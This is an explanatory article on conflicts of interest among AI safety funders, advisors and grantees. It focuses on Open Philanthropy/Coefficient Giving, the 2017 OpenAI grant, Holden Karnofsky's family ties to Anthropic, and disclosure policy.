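# Conflicts of interest among AI safety funders, advisors and grantees

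## Who funds AI safety work and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including a global catastrophe. Outside the AI companies, philanthropy funds much of the field. A few donors and grantmakers supply most of the money, and they often know the applicants as friends, relatives or former colleagues. Some also have investments in the companies whose products the researchers study. A conflict of interest exists when such a private tie or stake could influence, or could reasonably appear to influence, someone whose job is to judge on the merits.

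### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Most of its money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total funding for 2025 at over $1 billion across all causes, including over $200 million from other donors.

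A fast-growing share of that total goes to AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. One recent grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was for $160 million.

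Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, sets Coefficient beside the other funders. These are its larger entries as of 1 November 2026, with the Long-Term Future Fund added because of its part in the field's history:

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
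| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | not listed | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
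| Lightcone Commons | New grant process with several funders | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | Pooled fund for small and early grants | $1.2M | $4M |

Coefficient accounts for about 72 percent of the money from all thirteen funders in the bulletin in 2025, and about 54 percent of what Manifund expects for 2026. Both shares are rough. Manifund says its numbers are often best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. The $200 million for Longview is a target that Longview has since taken off its website. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient differs from Coefficient's own because Manifund added up two public grant lists.

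The fall from 72 to 54 percent makes the field look more varied than it is. Moskovitz's money also reaches applicants through other rows of the table. In the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied $34.10 million. Both also fund Lightcone Commons. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself and has taken over one of Coefficient's programmes. A 2026 Coefficient recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, mentions that its staff advise dozens of other AI safety funders. Coefficient's opinion of an applicant it has turned down may therefore also influence other funders.

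Pooled funds, which combine gifts from several donors and let managers or evaluators choose the grants, are much smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund gave roughly $5–6 million in 100 to 200 grants each year through 2024, and closed in August 2026. It was more important than its budget suggests because it funded individuals and new projects at a stage when few other funders would consider them.

AI companies pay for safety work too. The largest such funder is the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI resilience programme is run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In June 2026 the foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under that programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute. Employees of AI companies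 also donate as individuals, often from wealth that depends on their employer's share price. Astralis accepts no gifts from the major AI companies or their staff.

The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time. They have had years to hire from, advise and befriend the organisations they fund.

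### What makes something a conflict

A standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) gives a three-part definition in its chapter "Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest". The primary interest is what the role exists to serve, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or the donor's aim of reducing risks from AI for an AI safety grantmaker. A secondary interest is anything else the person might gain or want, such as money, promotion, recognition, or the chance to do a friend or colleague a favour. The conflict is the set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence decisions about the primary one.

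There is usually nothing wrong with the secondary interest itself, such as wanting a friend to do well. Most policies concentrate on money. The committee behind the definition thought money was easier to measure than other motives, and so easier to regulate fairly, but did not think it was more corrupting.

By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. It exists even when people say, as they often do and perhaps rightly, that they would never let it affect them. Outsiders can seldom establish what motivated a decision, and a serious attempt would mean prying into private lives. People can also be influenced without noticing. Judging the decision by its results doesn't help much, because it may only be possible to assess them after the damage has occurred. With grants for AI safety research, it may take years to learn whether a speculative line of research deserved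 its money, and many applications are close calls for which a careful reviewer could give good reasons either way.

The committee concluded that finding a conflict is a judgment about a person's situation, not their character. It also concluded that policies should stop distinguishing "actual" from "perceived" conflicts, a common contrast, because this suggests that no conflict exists until someone has behaved badly, when the problem is already misconduct. Many funders still define conflicts in terms of perception. The *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* (2023) of the Mellon Foundation, a large US private foundation, defines a conflict as an interest that people could reasonably perceive as impairing someone's objectivity. In practice, this definition and the committee's cover mostly the same cases, as long as "reasonably" excludes baseless suspicions.

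Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies chapter measures by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the stake is large, the relationship is long and close, and the person can decide alone. The harm is greater when the decision has wide effects and nobody independent reviews it. Some of these conditions are unusually strong in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's recruiting post estimates that one new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grant investigator, the staff member who examines the proposal. Coefficient Giving made that change to speed up grantmaking because it believes transformative AI may be only a few years away, and it has approved a $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation.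 The faster process isn't evidence of favouritism, but it makes grants depend more on the judgment of two people.

### Four kinds of conflict

The most familiar kind of conflict is personal, where a grantmaker's friend, partner or relative works for an organisation that wants money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave an example in a footnote to the 2025 letter. His wife had joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as a research manager. Coefficient first funded MATS in 2019, years before she worked there.

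Someone with a financial stake in a grant decision could gain or lose money from it. For example, a person who holds shares in an AI company might have to judge a proposal to campaign for stricter rules on that company. Even if the grant were a good one, it could lower the value of their shares.

Roles overlap because the field repeatedly calls on the same few experts, so an adviser or evaluator in one setting is an applicant in another. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its 2025 backers included Coefficient, SFF and a fund that the AI industry supports. In 2026, FAR.AI was also one of nine organisations on a panel that SFF's operating company consulted about disputed grants to others. The conflict is milder because the panel's opinions are not binding, and the company stresses that the panel cannot approve or veto anything.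 However, panel members still comment on other groups' funding while depending on the same funder for their own.

The conflict is stronger when a reviewer's own project is competing for the money the reviewer is helping to divide, because every low score for another applicant may leave more for the reviewer's team. The risk is that the reviewer will score others too harshly, which a rule written to catch favouritism can easily miss.

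A part-time fund manager with a demanding job elsewhere may have too little time for applications. The medical committee would call that a conflict of commitment rather than a conflict of interest. A hard choice between two worthy goals is also not a conflict of interest when both are part of the person's duty.

### The remedies

Internal disclosure means telling colleagues or decision-makers about the tie so that they can discount the person's advice, ask harder questions or hand the case to someone else. At Mellon, trustees, officers and other influential staff file a statement every year and must report any new conflict to the chief legal officer before the foundation acts on the transaction.

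Public disclosure gives other donors, rejected applicants and journalists the same information, so they can decide how far to trust the recommendation. It also gives staff a reason to avoid grants they would be embarrassed to explain. But a published note about a relationship reduces the privacy of two people, one of whom may never have worked for the funder. The National Academies committee accepted that privacy limits what institutions should publish, and suggested that anonymous or aggregate figures will sometimes be enough. It regarded disclosure as usually necessary but insufficient, because disclosing a stake does not remove it.

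In an independent review, someone without a stake in the decision checks it. This works only if the reviewer is also competent, and in a field this small a funder may struggle to find anyone who meets both conditions.

Recusal removes a conflicted person from a decision, but policies differ on how far the exclusion goes. When a matter goes to Mellon's board, the person may help gather information, though the foundation can bar them from that too, and they must leave the room for the deliberation and vote. The distinction between gathering information and deciding matters because a grantmaker who knows an applicant well may have both the best information about them and the strongest bias. Medicine has the same dilemma, and the committee would sometimes let a scientist who owns the patent on a discovery take part in an early trial of it if the trial cannot be run safely without them.

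Divestment, which means selling or giving away the asset, is the only remedy here that removes the conflict itself. According to Manifund, Coefficient and Good Ventures have begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and in October 2026 Coefficient announced that by default they would donate the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The stated aim is to keep their funding of AI policy free of any financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect. Divestment doesn't work for personal ties such as friendships, so for those a funder has to rely on the other four remedies.

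### What US law requires

US federal tax law is strict about a narrow set of dealings between a private foundation, the legal form many wealthy families use for their giving, and its insiders. It penalises these as "self-dealing". The IRS guidance page *Private foundations* lists the forbidden acts, which include sales, leases and loans between the foundation and an insider, excessive pay, and any other use of the foundation's assets for an insider's benefit. A fair price is no defence, so leasing an office from a trustee at the market rent is still self-dealing.

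According to the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing*, an insider who engages in self-dealing owes a tax of 10 percent of the amount involved for each year or part of a year, and 200 percent if the parties do not undo the transaction in time. A manager who knowingly took part owes 5 percent, and 50 percent for refusing to help correct it, with each tax capped at $20,000 per act.

The outcome then depends on who counts as an insider, which the statute calls a "disqualified person". The IRS's *IRC Section 4946* lists substantial donors, the foundation's officers, directors and trustees, their families, and businesses in which these people together hold more than 35 percent. Family means spouses, ancestors, descendants and descendants' spouses. The IRS's *Member of the family* explicitly excludes brothers and sisters. Friends, housemates, colleagues and unmarried partners are not on the list either.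 A grant investigator who is not an officer and has no general authority over policy may not be a disqualified person.

A foundation's grant to a public charity is not self-dealing merely because a foundation manager is also an officer or trustee of the charity. In one ruling, the IRS allowed a foundation to pay to modernise a hospital even though two people were trustees of both. The self-dealing rules apply only to private foundations, so they do not cover a pooled fund inside a public charity.

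Beyond this, funders write their own rules. The IRS's *Form 1023* guidance encourages charities to adopt a conflict of interest policy, but the Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* points out that the IRS does not require one for tax exemption. The IRS drafted its sample policy for healthcare organisations in the late 1990s. It deals mainly with the financial conflicts of directors and officers, rather than with personal ones such as a programme officer reviewing a friend's grant proposal.

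Mellon's broad conflict-of-interest policy covers programme officers as well as trustees, and counts siblings and domestic partners as relatives. Staff must disclose a grant to a university that employs their spouse, and need permission before they join a grantee's board. For 18 months after programme staff leave, the foundation makes no grant that would directly benefit them financially. The policy does not list friendship among its examples, but the chief legal officer may decide that an unlisted case falls within its spirit. Programme officers can accept a friendly dinner invitation from an applicant if refusing would cause needless offence.

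## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and Holden Karnofsky's family ties to AI companies

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who also advised his organisation, and he was engaged to the sister of one of them. The grant gave him a seat on OpenAI's board. His fiancée, Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, where she is president and he now works. In later years the case also involved a very large financial stake. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy.

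### The purpose of the grant

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) publicly explains the grant's terms and the reasons for it. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend on any of its work. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy got no equity.

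Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but its main reason for the grant was the partnership. It expected a handful of industry laboratories to matter a great deal for AI risk, namely those that were trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did), were advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. Such a laboratory could give safety researchers somewhere to work, make their subject respectable and help shape policy discussions if transformative AI came soon. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, the best fits. It also expected to learn about the field and meet top researchers through a close relationship with one of them.

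Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), for close analysis of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

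Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. It explained that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it so hard to predict more than ten years ahead that it would rather be well placed to respond to many situations than bet on one line of research. It normally avoided providing too much of any organisation's budget, because the organisation could become dependent on it and accountable to nobody else. This worried it less than usual because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

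OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal for a partnership.

### What Open Philanthropy disclosed and what it left out

In the "Relationship disclosures" section at the end of the write-up, Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. US self-dealing rules do not cover such ties, so Open Philanthropy disclosed them voluntarily.

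Readers could see that a conflict existed, but not how Open Philanthropy had dealt with it. Open Philanthropy did not say whether Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano had recused themselves from any part of the decision, and it did not name the grant investigator. The investigator worked for an organisation that Karnofsky ran and had to assess a plan in which Karnofsky played the main part.

A more serious gap is that the write-up does not make clear whether Amodei and Christiano, who were both advisers to Open Philanthropy and employees of OpenAI, gave opinions about OpenAI. Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates "in large part" on the opinions of its technical advisers, and it consulted its advisers again when it discussed the grant. If Amodei and Christiano gave opinions about OpenAI, two of its own staff helped the funder to assess it; otherwise,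 other advisers must have supplied the judgement.

OpenAI staff also reviewed the text before publication. A funder might reasonably allow this, for example to catch factual errors or protect confidential information, but Open Philanthropy did not say what OpenAI could ask it to change. The text was the main public evidence on whether the grant was sound.

There were some checks on the decision. Open Philanthropy first talked to other organisations, including safety groups and other AI laboratories, and it could only recommend the grant to the donors. But the donors had little means of checking a recommendation themselves. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations, reproduces an older governance statement in which Open Philanthropy described Good Ventures as having no employees and relying largely on Open Philanthropy's staff.

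Complete recusal would have been awkward because the expected benefit depended on Karnofsky taking the board seat, so somebody had to ask him whether he wanted it and what he thought he could achieve there. He could have answered those questions and left the judgement to colleagues, the donors and technical reviewers from outside OpenAI. Open Philanthropy could also have proposed another director, although someone OpenAI's researchers didn't know might have had less influence with them than Karnofsky, who lived with two of them.

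### Criticism and defence

Open Philanthropy treated the personal ties partly as an asset. It expected communication to be easier because both organisations were in San Francisco and some of their staff already knew each other informally. This is plausible, since people tend to be franker with friends than with a visiting director. But a director also has to question managers and sometimes oppose them, which is harder when the managers are friends or relatives.

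That difficulty grew after 2017. Karnofsky's partner, Daniela Amodei, also worked at OpenAI, and she and her brother both became vice presidents there after Karnofsky had joined the board, as a commenter called Ofer pointed out under Karnofsky's *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI* (2023). As a board member, Karnofsky was helping to supervise an organisation that they helped to manage.

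The early criticism was about strategy. Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), a blog post from the weeks after the grant, argues that OpenAI is harmful whether or not its research leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If the research does lead there, a second strong laboratory makes a race with DeepMind more likely, and each may neglect safety for fear that the other will finish first. OpenAI would also help less careful groups to catch up by publishing its results. If the research does not lead to superintelligence, as Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI takes money, attention and talented people away from groups working on the real problem.

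Hoffman observed that this was Open Philanthropy's largest grant so far, bigger than its recent grants to four other AI risk organisations combined. He argued that, since Open Philanthropy did not believe OpenAI was short of money, the grant also diverted a good part of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

Several readers disagreed with Hoffman in the comments. One objected that the race was not between two parties, since Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory and others were older than OpenAI. Andrew Schreiber thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start a race, especially in Asia. Another commenter expected people to take safety more seriously when it came from an organisation that also did excellent research, which is close to Open Philanthropy's reasoning. A commenter also claimed that safety-minded staff, and now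 Karnofsky, had already made OpenAI much less open than its name implied. Hoffman replied that he trusted hints from insiders much less than institutional incentives and public commitments.

Hoffman wrote in his post that Christiano was his former housemate, but he did not mention Karnofsky's engagement or household. The funder, the grantee and one of the grant's main critics therefore all had personal links to Christiano.

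Later critics argued that conflicts of interest like this one weaken trust in the funder whatever the merits of the grant, set a bad example and make it harder for people to get serious concerns heard. They wanted funders to avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that outsiders would not have to work out how suspicious each grant was. One response was to ask whether, in hindsight, anything had actually been wrong with the grant. That does not answer the criticism, because a grant can turn out well after a poor process, and outsiders can check only the process. However, few people in 2017 understood both AI research and its risks, and many of them knew each other, so a funder that followed the critics' standard and refused every grant with an awkward connection might have had little left to fund.

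### The results, and whether OpenAI needed the money

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by asking whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading laboratories, and whether the two organisations' leaders still agreed on the main risks. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewal. The write-up, still online in 2025, contains no findings from those reviews.

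Supporters of the grant credit Karnofsky with keeping OpenAI's leaders aware of safety and governance and pressing them to spend time on both. They also believe that the board seat led to good changes, but cite legal limits on what they can make public. Directors normally have duties of confidentiality, so the lack of detail isn't suspicious, but it means outsiders have to rely on the word of people who favoured the grant.

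Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, reportedly citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy research analyst, joined the board that September. She left in November 2023, after the board tried and failed to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Some people who think the original grant was reasonable regard the loss of this board seat as the real mistake, since Open Philanthropy had wanted influence over OpenAI from the deal.

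Critics and defenders of the grant disagree about what OpenAI would have done without the money. Defenders point out that OpenAI already existed, and they think it extremely unlikely that it would have failed to get started. They argue that with less cash, it would have turned to investors sooner, so its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm would have happened earlier. Or its original donors, who had promised up to $1 billion, might have given more. In the first case, the grant may even have slightly delayed OpenAI's commercial shift.

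Critics can argue that the grant mattered even if OpenAI would have started without it. Without the grant, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from investors, or might have run short of money before it produced anything impressive enough to attract Microsoft's $1 billion. One critic compared the research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. In this comparison, $30 million buys an organisation with no other money a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough. If the organisation can already afford 100 draws, the extra 30 raise its chance from about 63 to 73 percent. If it already has $1 billion, they make almost no difference. Defenders reject the comparison because investors often back AI laboratories for their staff and modest progress, without waiting for a breakthrough.

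Much therefore depends on how much of the promised $1 billion OpenAI could have obtained. Open Philanthropy's remark that OpenAI had other significant funding supports the defenders, but it also means that the partnership had to justify most of the $30 million. The partnership's value depended on how sincere OpenAI's leaders were and how far they would listen, which Open Philanthropy had to judge. Karnofsky's friends at OpenAI could tell him a lot about that, but his friendship with them could also have biased him.

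### Karnofsky's roles after Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei were among a group who left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. They worried, among other things, that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). The new company changed Karnofsky's conflict of interest. The risk in 2017 was that Open Philanthropy would be too generous to OpenAI, but from 2021 his family owned part of a company that Open Philanthropy's grantees might study, criticise or want to regulate.

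Grants to other organizations could affect Anthropic's value, and might raise it if they funded research the company could use. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had also invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017, so readers could no longer expect to find such ties on its grant pages. Karnofsky disclosed his wife's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic on his blog, Cold Takes.

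| Period | Karnofsky's role at Open Philanthropy | His role elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Chief executive (co-chief executive from mid-2021) and board member | Director of OpenAI |
| 2021 to March 2023 | Co-chief executive and board member | |
| March to July 2023 | On leave from the co-chief executive role, board member | Exploring work on AI safety standards |
| July 2023 to April 2024 | Director of AI Strategy and board member | |
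| April 2024 to January 2025 | Board member at first, leaving date unknown | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment |
| Since January 2025 | On neither board by 2025 | Member of technical staff at Anthropic |

In February 2023 Karnofsky announced a leave of absence of about three months, possibly longer, to try working on AI safety directly. He wanted to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that tests had found too dangerous. Companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might later. He hoped to help the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was already developing such standards and that his former housemate Christiano had founded.

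Ofer, the commenter who had brought up the vice presidencies, asked how Karnofsky would handle his conflict in this work. Ofer argued that AI companies could easily end up with rules designed mainly to look helpful and to keep governments from regulating them. A conflict of interest could make a sincere adviser more comfortable with weak rules, mostly through bias and self-deception.

Karnofsky answered in March that he planned to be highly transparent, and that he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he thought someone might not know about it. He was still only exploring, and might only give advice, without formal powers, or decide that he could not work on standards at all. He also pointed out that people employed by AI companies had a more direct conflict than his and would still have to take part in the discussion. That is a fair point about who should be heard, but people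 may mistake a senior figure at the field's largest funder for a neutral party, which they would not do with a company employee. Many of those he advised might also hope for grants from his organisation, which could make them reluctant to disagree with him.

In July 2023 Open Philanthropy announced that he would stay on as Director of AI Strategy rather than return as co-chief executive, and that Alexander Berger would run the organisation alone. The new title left people unsure how much influence he had over grants, and Karnofsky gave this as a reason for leaving the staff nine months later. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he no longer had much to do with grantmaking and that it was a significant problem if people thought otherwise, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He also wanted to get away from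 the power a funder has over the people around it.

Karnofsky addressed the conflict by leaving his job, a more thorough remedy than recusing himself from particular grants, but he left about three years after Anthropic was founded. For the first two of those years he was still helping to lead Open Philanthropy, and he does not explain in any of his statements whether he recused himself from AI grants that could have affected Anthropic.

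### His wife's equity

In his March 2023 reply, Karnofsky also said that his wife had pledged to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic equity but none of her OpenAI equity. He said the pledge was not legally binding and that she might pledge more later if there was a compelling reason.

When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie a year later, a commenter named Adam Scholl guessed that he could be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. Scholl asked whether the couple might sell the Anthropic equity. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to give up all of it. He said that the decision was hers and that the shares carried voting rights that mattered for Anthropic's governance. He also doubted that selling would make much difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president.

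The point about voting has some merit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's filing for its planned stock-market listing that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. A founder's votes could therefore matter a great deal for safety. But a founder who has promised to give away most of her shares must eventually give them up, so the argument supports delaying the donation more than it supports keeping the shares.

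Divestment could reduce the conflict, though Karnofsky is right that it would not end one that comes from a marriage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported from the same filing that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares worth roughly $14 billion, and that a listing could double that value. If the 80 percent pledge covers all of Daniela Amodei's shares, the remaining fifth is worth about $2.8 billion. The pledged shares aren't neutral either, because a higher share price would give her more money to direct to causes she cares about.

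As evidence that the money did not determine his opinions, Karnofsky pointed to his public statement that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that almost everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, lower the expected value of the equity. He did not expect this to reassure everyone. A pause would be costly for Anthropic, but the effect of the voluntary standards he worked on is harder to know, because they could restrain Anthropic, improve its reputation or persuade governments that strict laws were unnecessary.

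### His seats on the funder's boards

Karnofsky kept some authority at Open Philanthropy after he left the staff. When Open Philanthropy became an independent company in 2017, it set up a Board of Managers, comparable to a board of directors, with Karnofsky as one of its five members. The older governance statement on LittleSis also lists him on the board of a related nonprofit, which employs researchers. When he joined Carnegie, he wrote that he would remain on the board "at least for the time being". He was then helping to govern the largest funder of AI safety while his wife was president of an AI company.

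He has since left both boards. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Governance* page lists Cari Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld as the managers of the company that employs the grantmaking staff, and it doesn't list Karnofsky on the nonprofit's board either. Coefficient Giving's 2026 equivalent, *Our Structure*, doesn't list him on either board. Neither page gives a date or reason for his departure, so it isn't clear whether he resigned before he started at Anthropic in January 2025 or months later. If the roles overlapped even briefly, an Anthropic employee was helping to oversee a funder whose grants could affect Anthropic and its competitors.

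Anthropic did not announce that it had hired him. Mathews and Goldman reported the move in February 2025, after he updated his LinkedIn profile, and a company spokesperson confirmed it. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models, and on plans for highly advanced AI. At the time of the report, his manager was Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, rather than his wife or her brother.

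Karnofsky's job at Anthropic makes clear whom he represents, so people can now discount his views on safety standards as they would any Anthropic employee's. He still has a conflict of interest inside the company. A safety policy sometimes has to delay a profitable product, and he helps design Anthropic's policy while his household has billions of dollars that depend on the company's success.

### Other moves between the funder and AI companies

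Other people at Open Philanthropy have also held positions at Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser worked at the funder while sitting on Anthropic's board. Unlike Karnofsky, he resolved the overlap by giving up the company role. In its May 2024 announcement, *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, Anthropic said Muehlhauser had resigned to focus on Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser has also said that the seat conflicted with the funder's policy advocacy. That explanation prompted the objection that if a director of Anthropic could not also support strong regulation, this reflected badly on Anthropic.

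According to Open Philanthropy, Zach Robinson was its chief of staff until early 2023. By 2024 he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Another trustee, Jason Matheny, resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the think tank he runs. Christiano stepped down as a trustee in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

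The disclosure about Christiano's latest appointment was more detailed than the one in 2017 because it specified which decisions he would stay out of. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he would join its board and its safety and security committee. He is also a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The foundation said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. However, this recusal deprives the government of one of its most experienced evaluators.

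The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic at the end of October 2025, the best-explained move from the funder's staff to an AI company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his nearly seven years at the funder, where he came to lead a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, such as how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He was a researcher rather than a grant investigator, but this work was meant to inform Open Philanthropy's funding choices. At Anthropic he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that describes how Claude should behave.

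Carlsmith thought this might be the most useful thing he could do and that his background suited it especially well. He also wanted to see first-hand how a leading company develops AI, after years of writing about it. He believed Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can demonstrate careful practices, share evidence of danger and support suitable regulation. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he did not think the decision depended on it, since a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall.

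He still had reservations about joining Anthropic. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also worried that Anthropic already employed too many of the people who care most about AI safety, which could make them think alike and discourage criticism of the company, but he decided to accept this downside.

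Karnofsky also negotiated over what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to keep the company's communications staff informed about his AI writing, and recognised that social pressure could still restrict him.

Carlsmith acknowledged that a salary and equity could make him reluctant to push for things that would hurt Anthropic commercially. He planned to limit his spending and commitments so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. He already owned shares in other companies whose value depends on AI. One critic asked why he would take equity at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release of Claude was unsafe. Refusing the equity would have been a more reliable safeguard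 than modest spending, because a person who does not need money may still dislike losing a lot of it.

### What the prospect of a job does to a grantmaker

The possibility of such a move can influence grantmakers long before they apply for a job. Someone who might want to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it now. They might hesitate to fund its harshest critics, or ask fewer questions about a project that its staff support. Having former colleagues who already moved there gives them a personal reason too. This can happen without the grantmaker having any bargain in mind, and they may sincerely believe that the critics' proposals are weak.

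The effect may be limited. Someone who wants to be hired for good judgement gains little from recommending poor grants, and an AI company may value a person who has criticised it intelligently. People who join Anthropic may have admired it for years, in which case their opinions led to the job rather than the other way round. Carlsmith's move does not show that the prospect of a job influenced his earlier research, and Karnofsky had much closer ties to Anthropic than any job could have given him.

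Ordinary conflict rules do not suit this problem well. The Mellon Foundation's 18-month rule for departing programme staff covers only its own grants, but a frontier AI company can gain or lose from a funder's work without receiving a grant. A more suitable rule would require staff to tell a manager when they begin serious job discussions with an AI company, and to stop handling grants that could noticeably help or harm it. This rule would miss people who only hope for an offer. A compulsory gap between leaving a funder and joining an AI company would catch more of them, but would also make grantmaking less attractive to the AI experts Coefficient Giving is struggling to hire.

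## Open Philanthropy's policy: from public to internal disclosure

In August 2017, five months after disclosing Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of that kind. Its grant investigators have since told colleagues about their relationships with applicants, but the public has seldom learned of them. Coefficient Giving has kept this system. It publishes a summary of its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders know roughly how the process should work, but they usually can't tell whether a particular grant involved a conflict.

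### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for the change. The funder's thinking about what was important to share had evolved, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy also took most of the old disclosures off its website, but kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant. The disclosure about OpenAI stayed online. The funder may still publish a relationship if it thinks this would help other donors learn from its work.

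Internal disclosure remained compulsory. Investigators have to report relationships that might be relevant, and those who approve grants have to consider them first.

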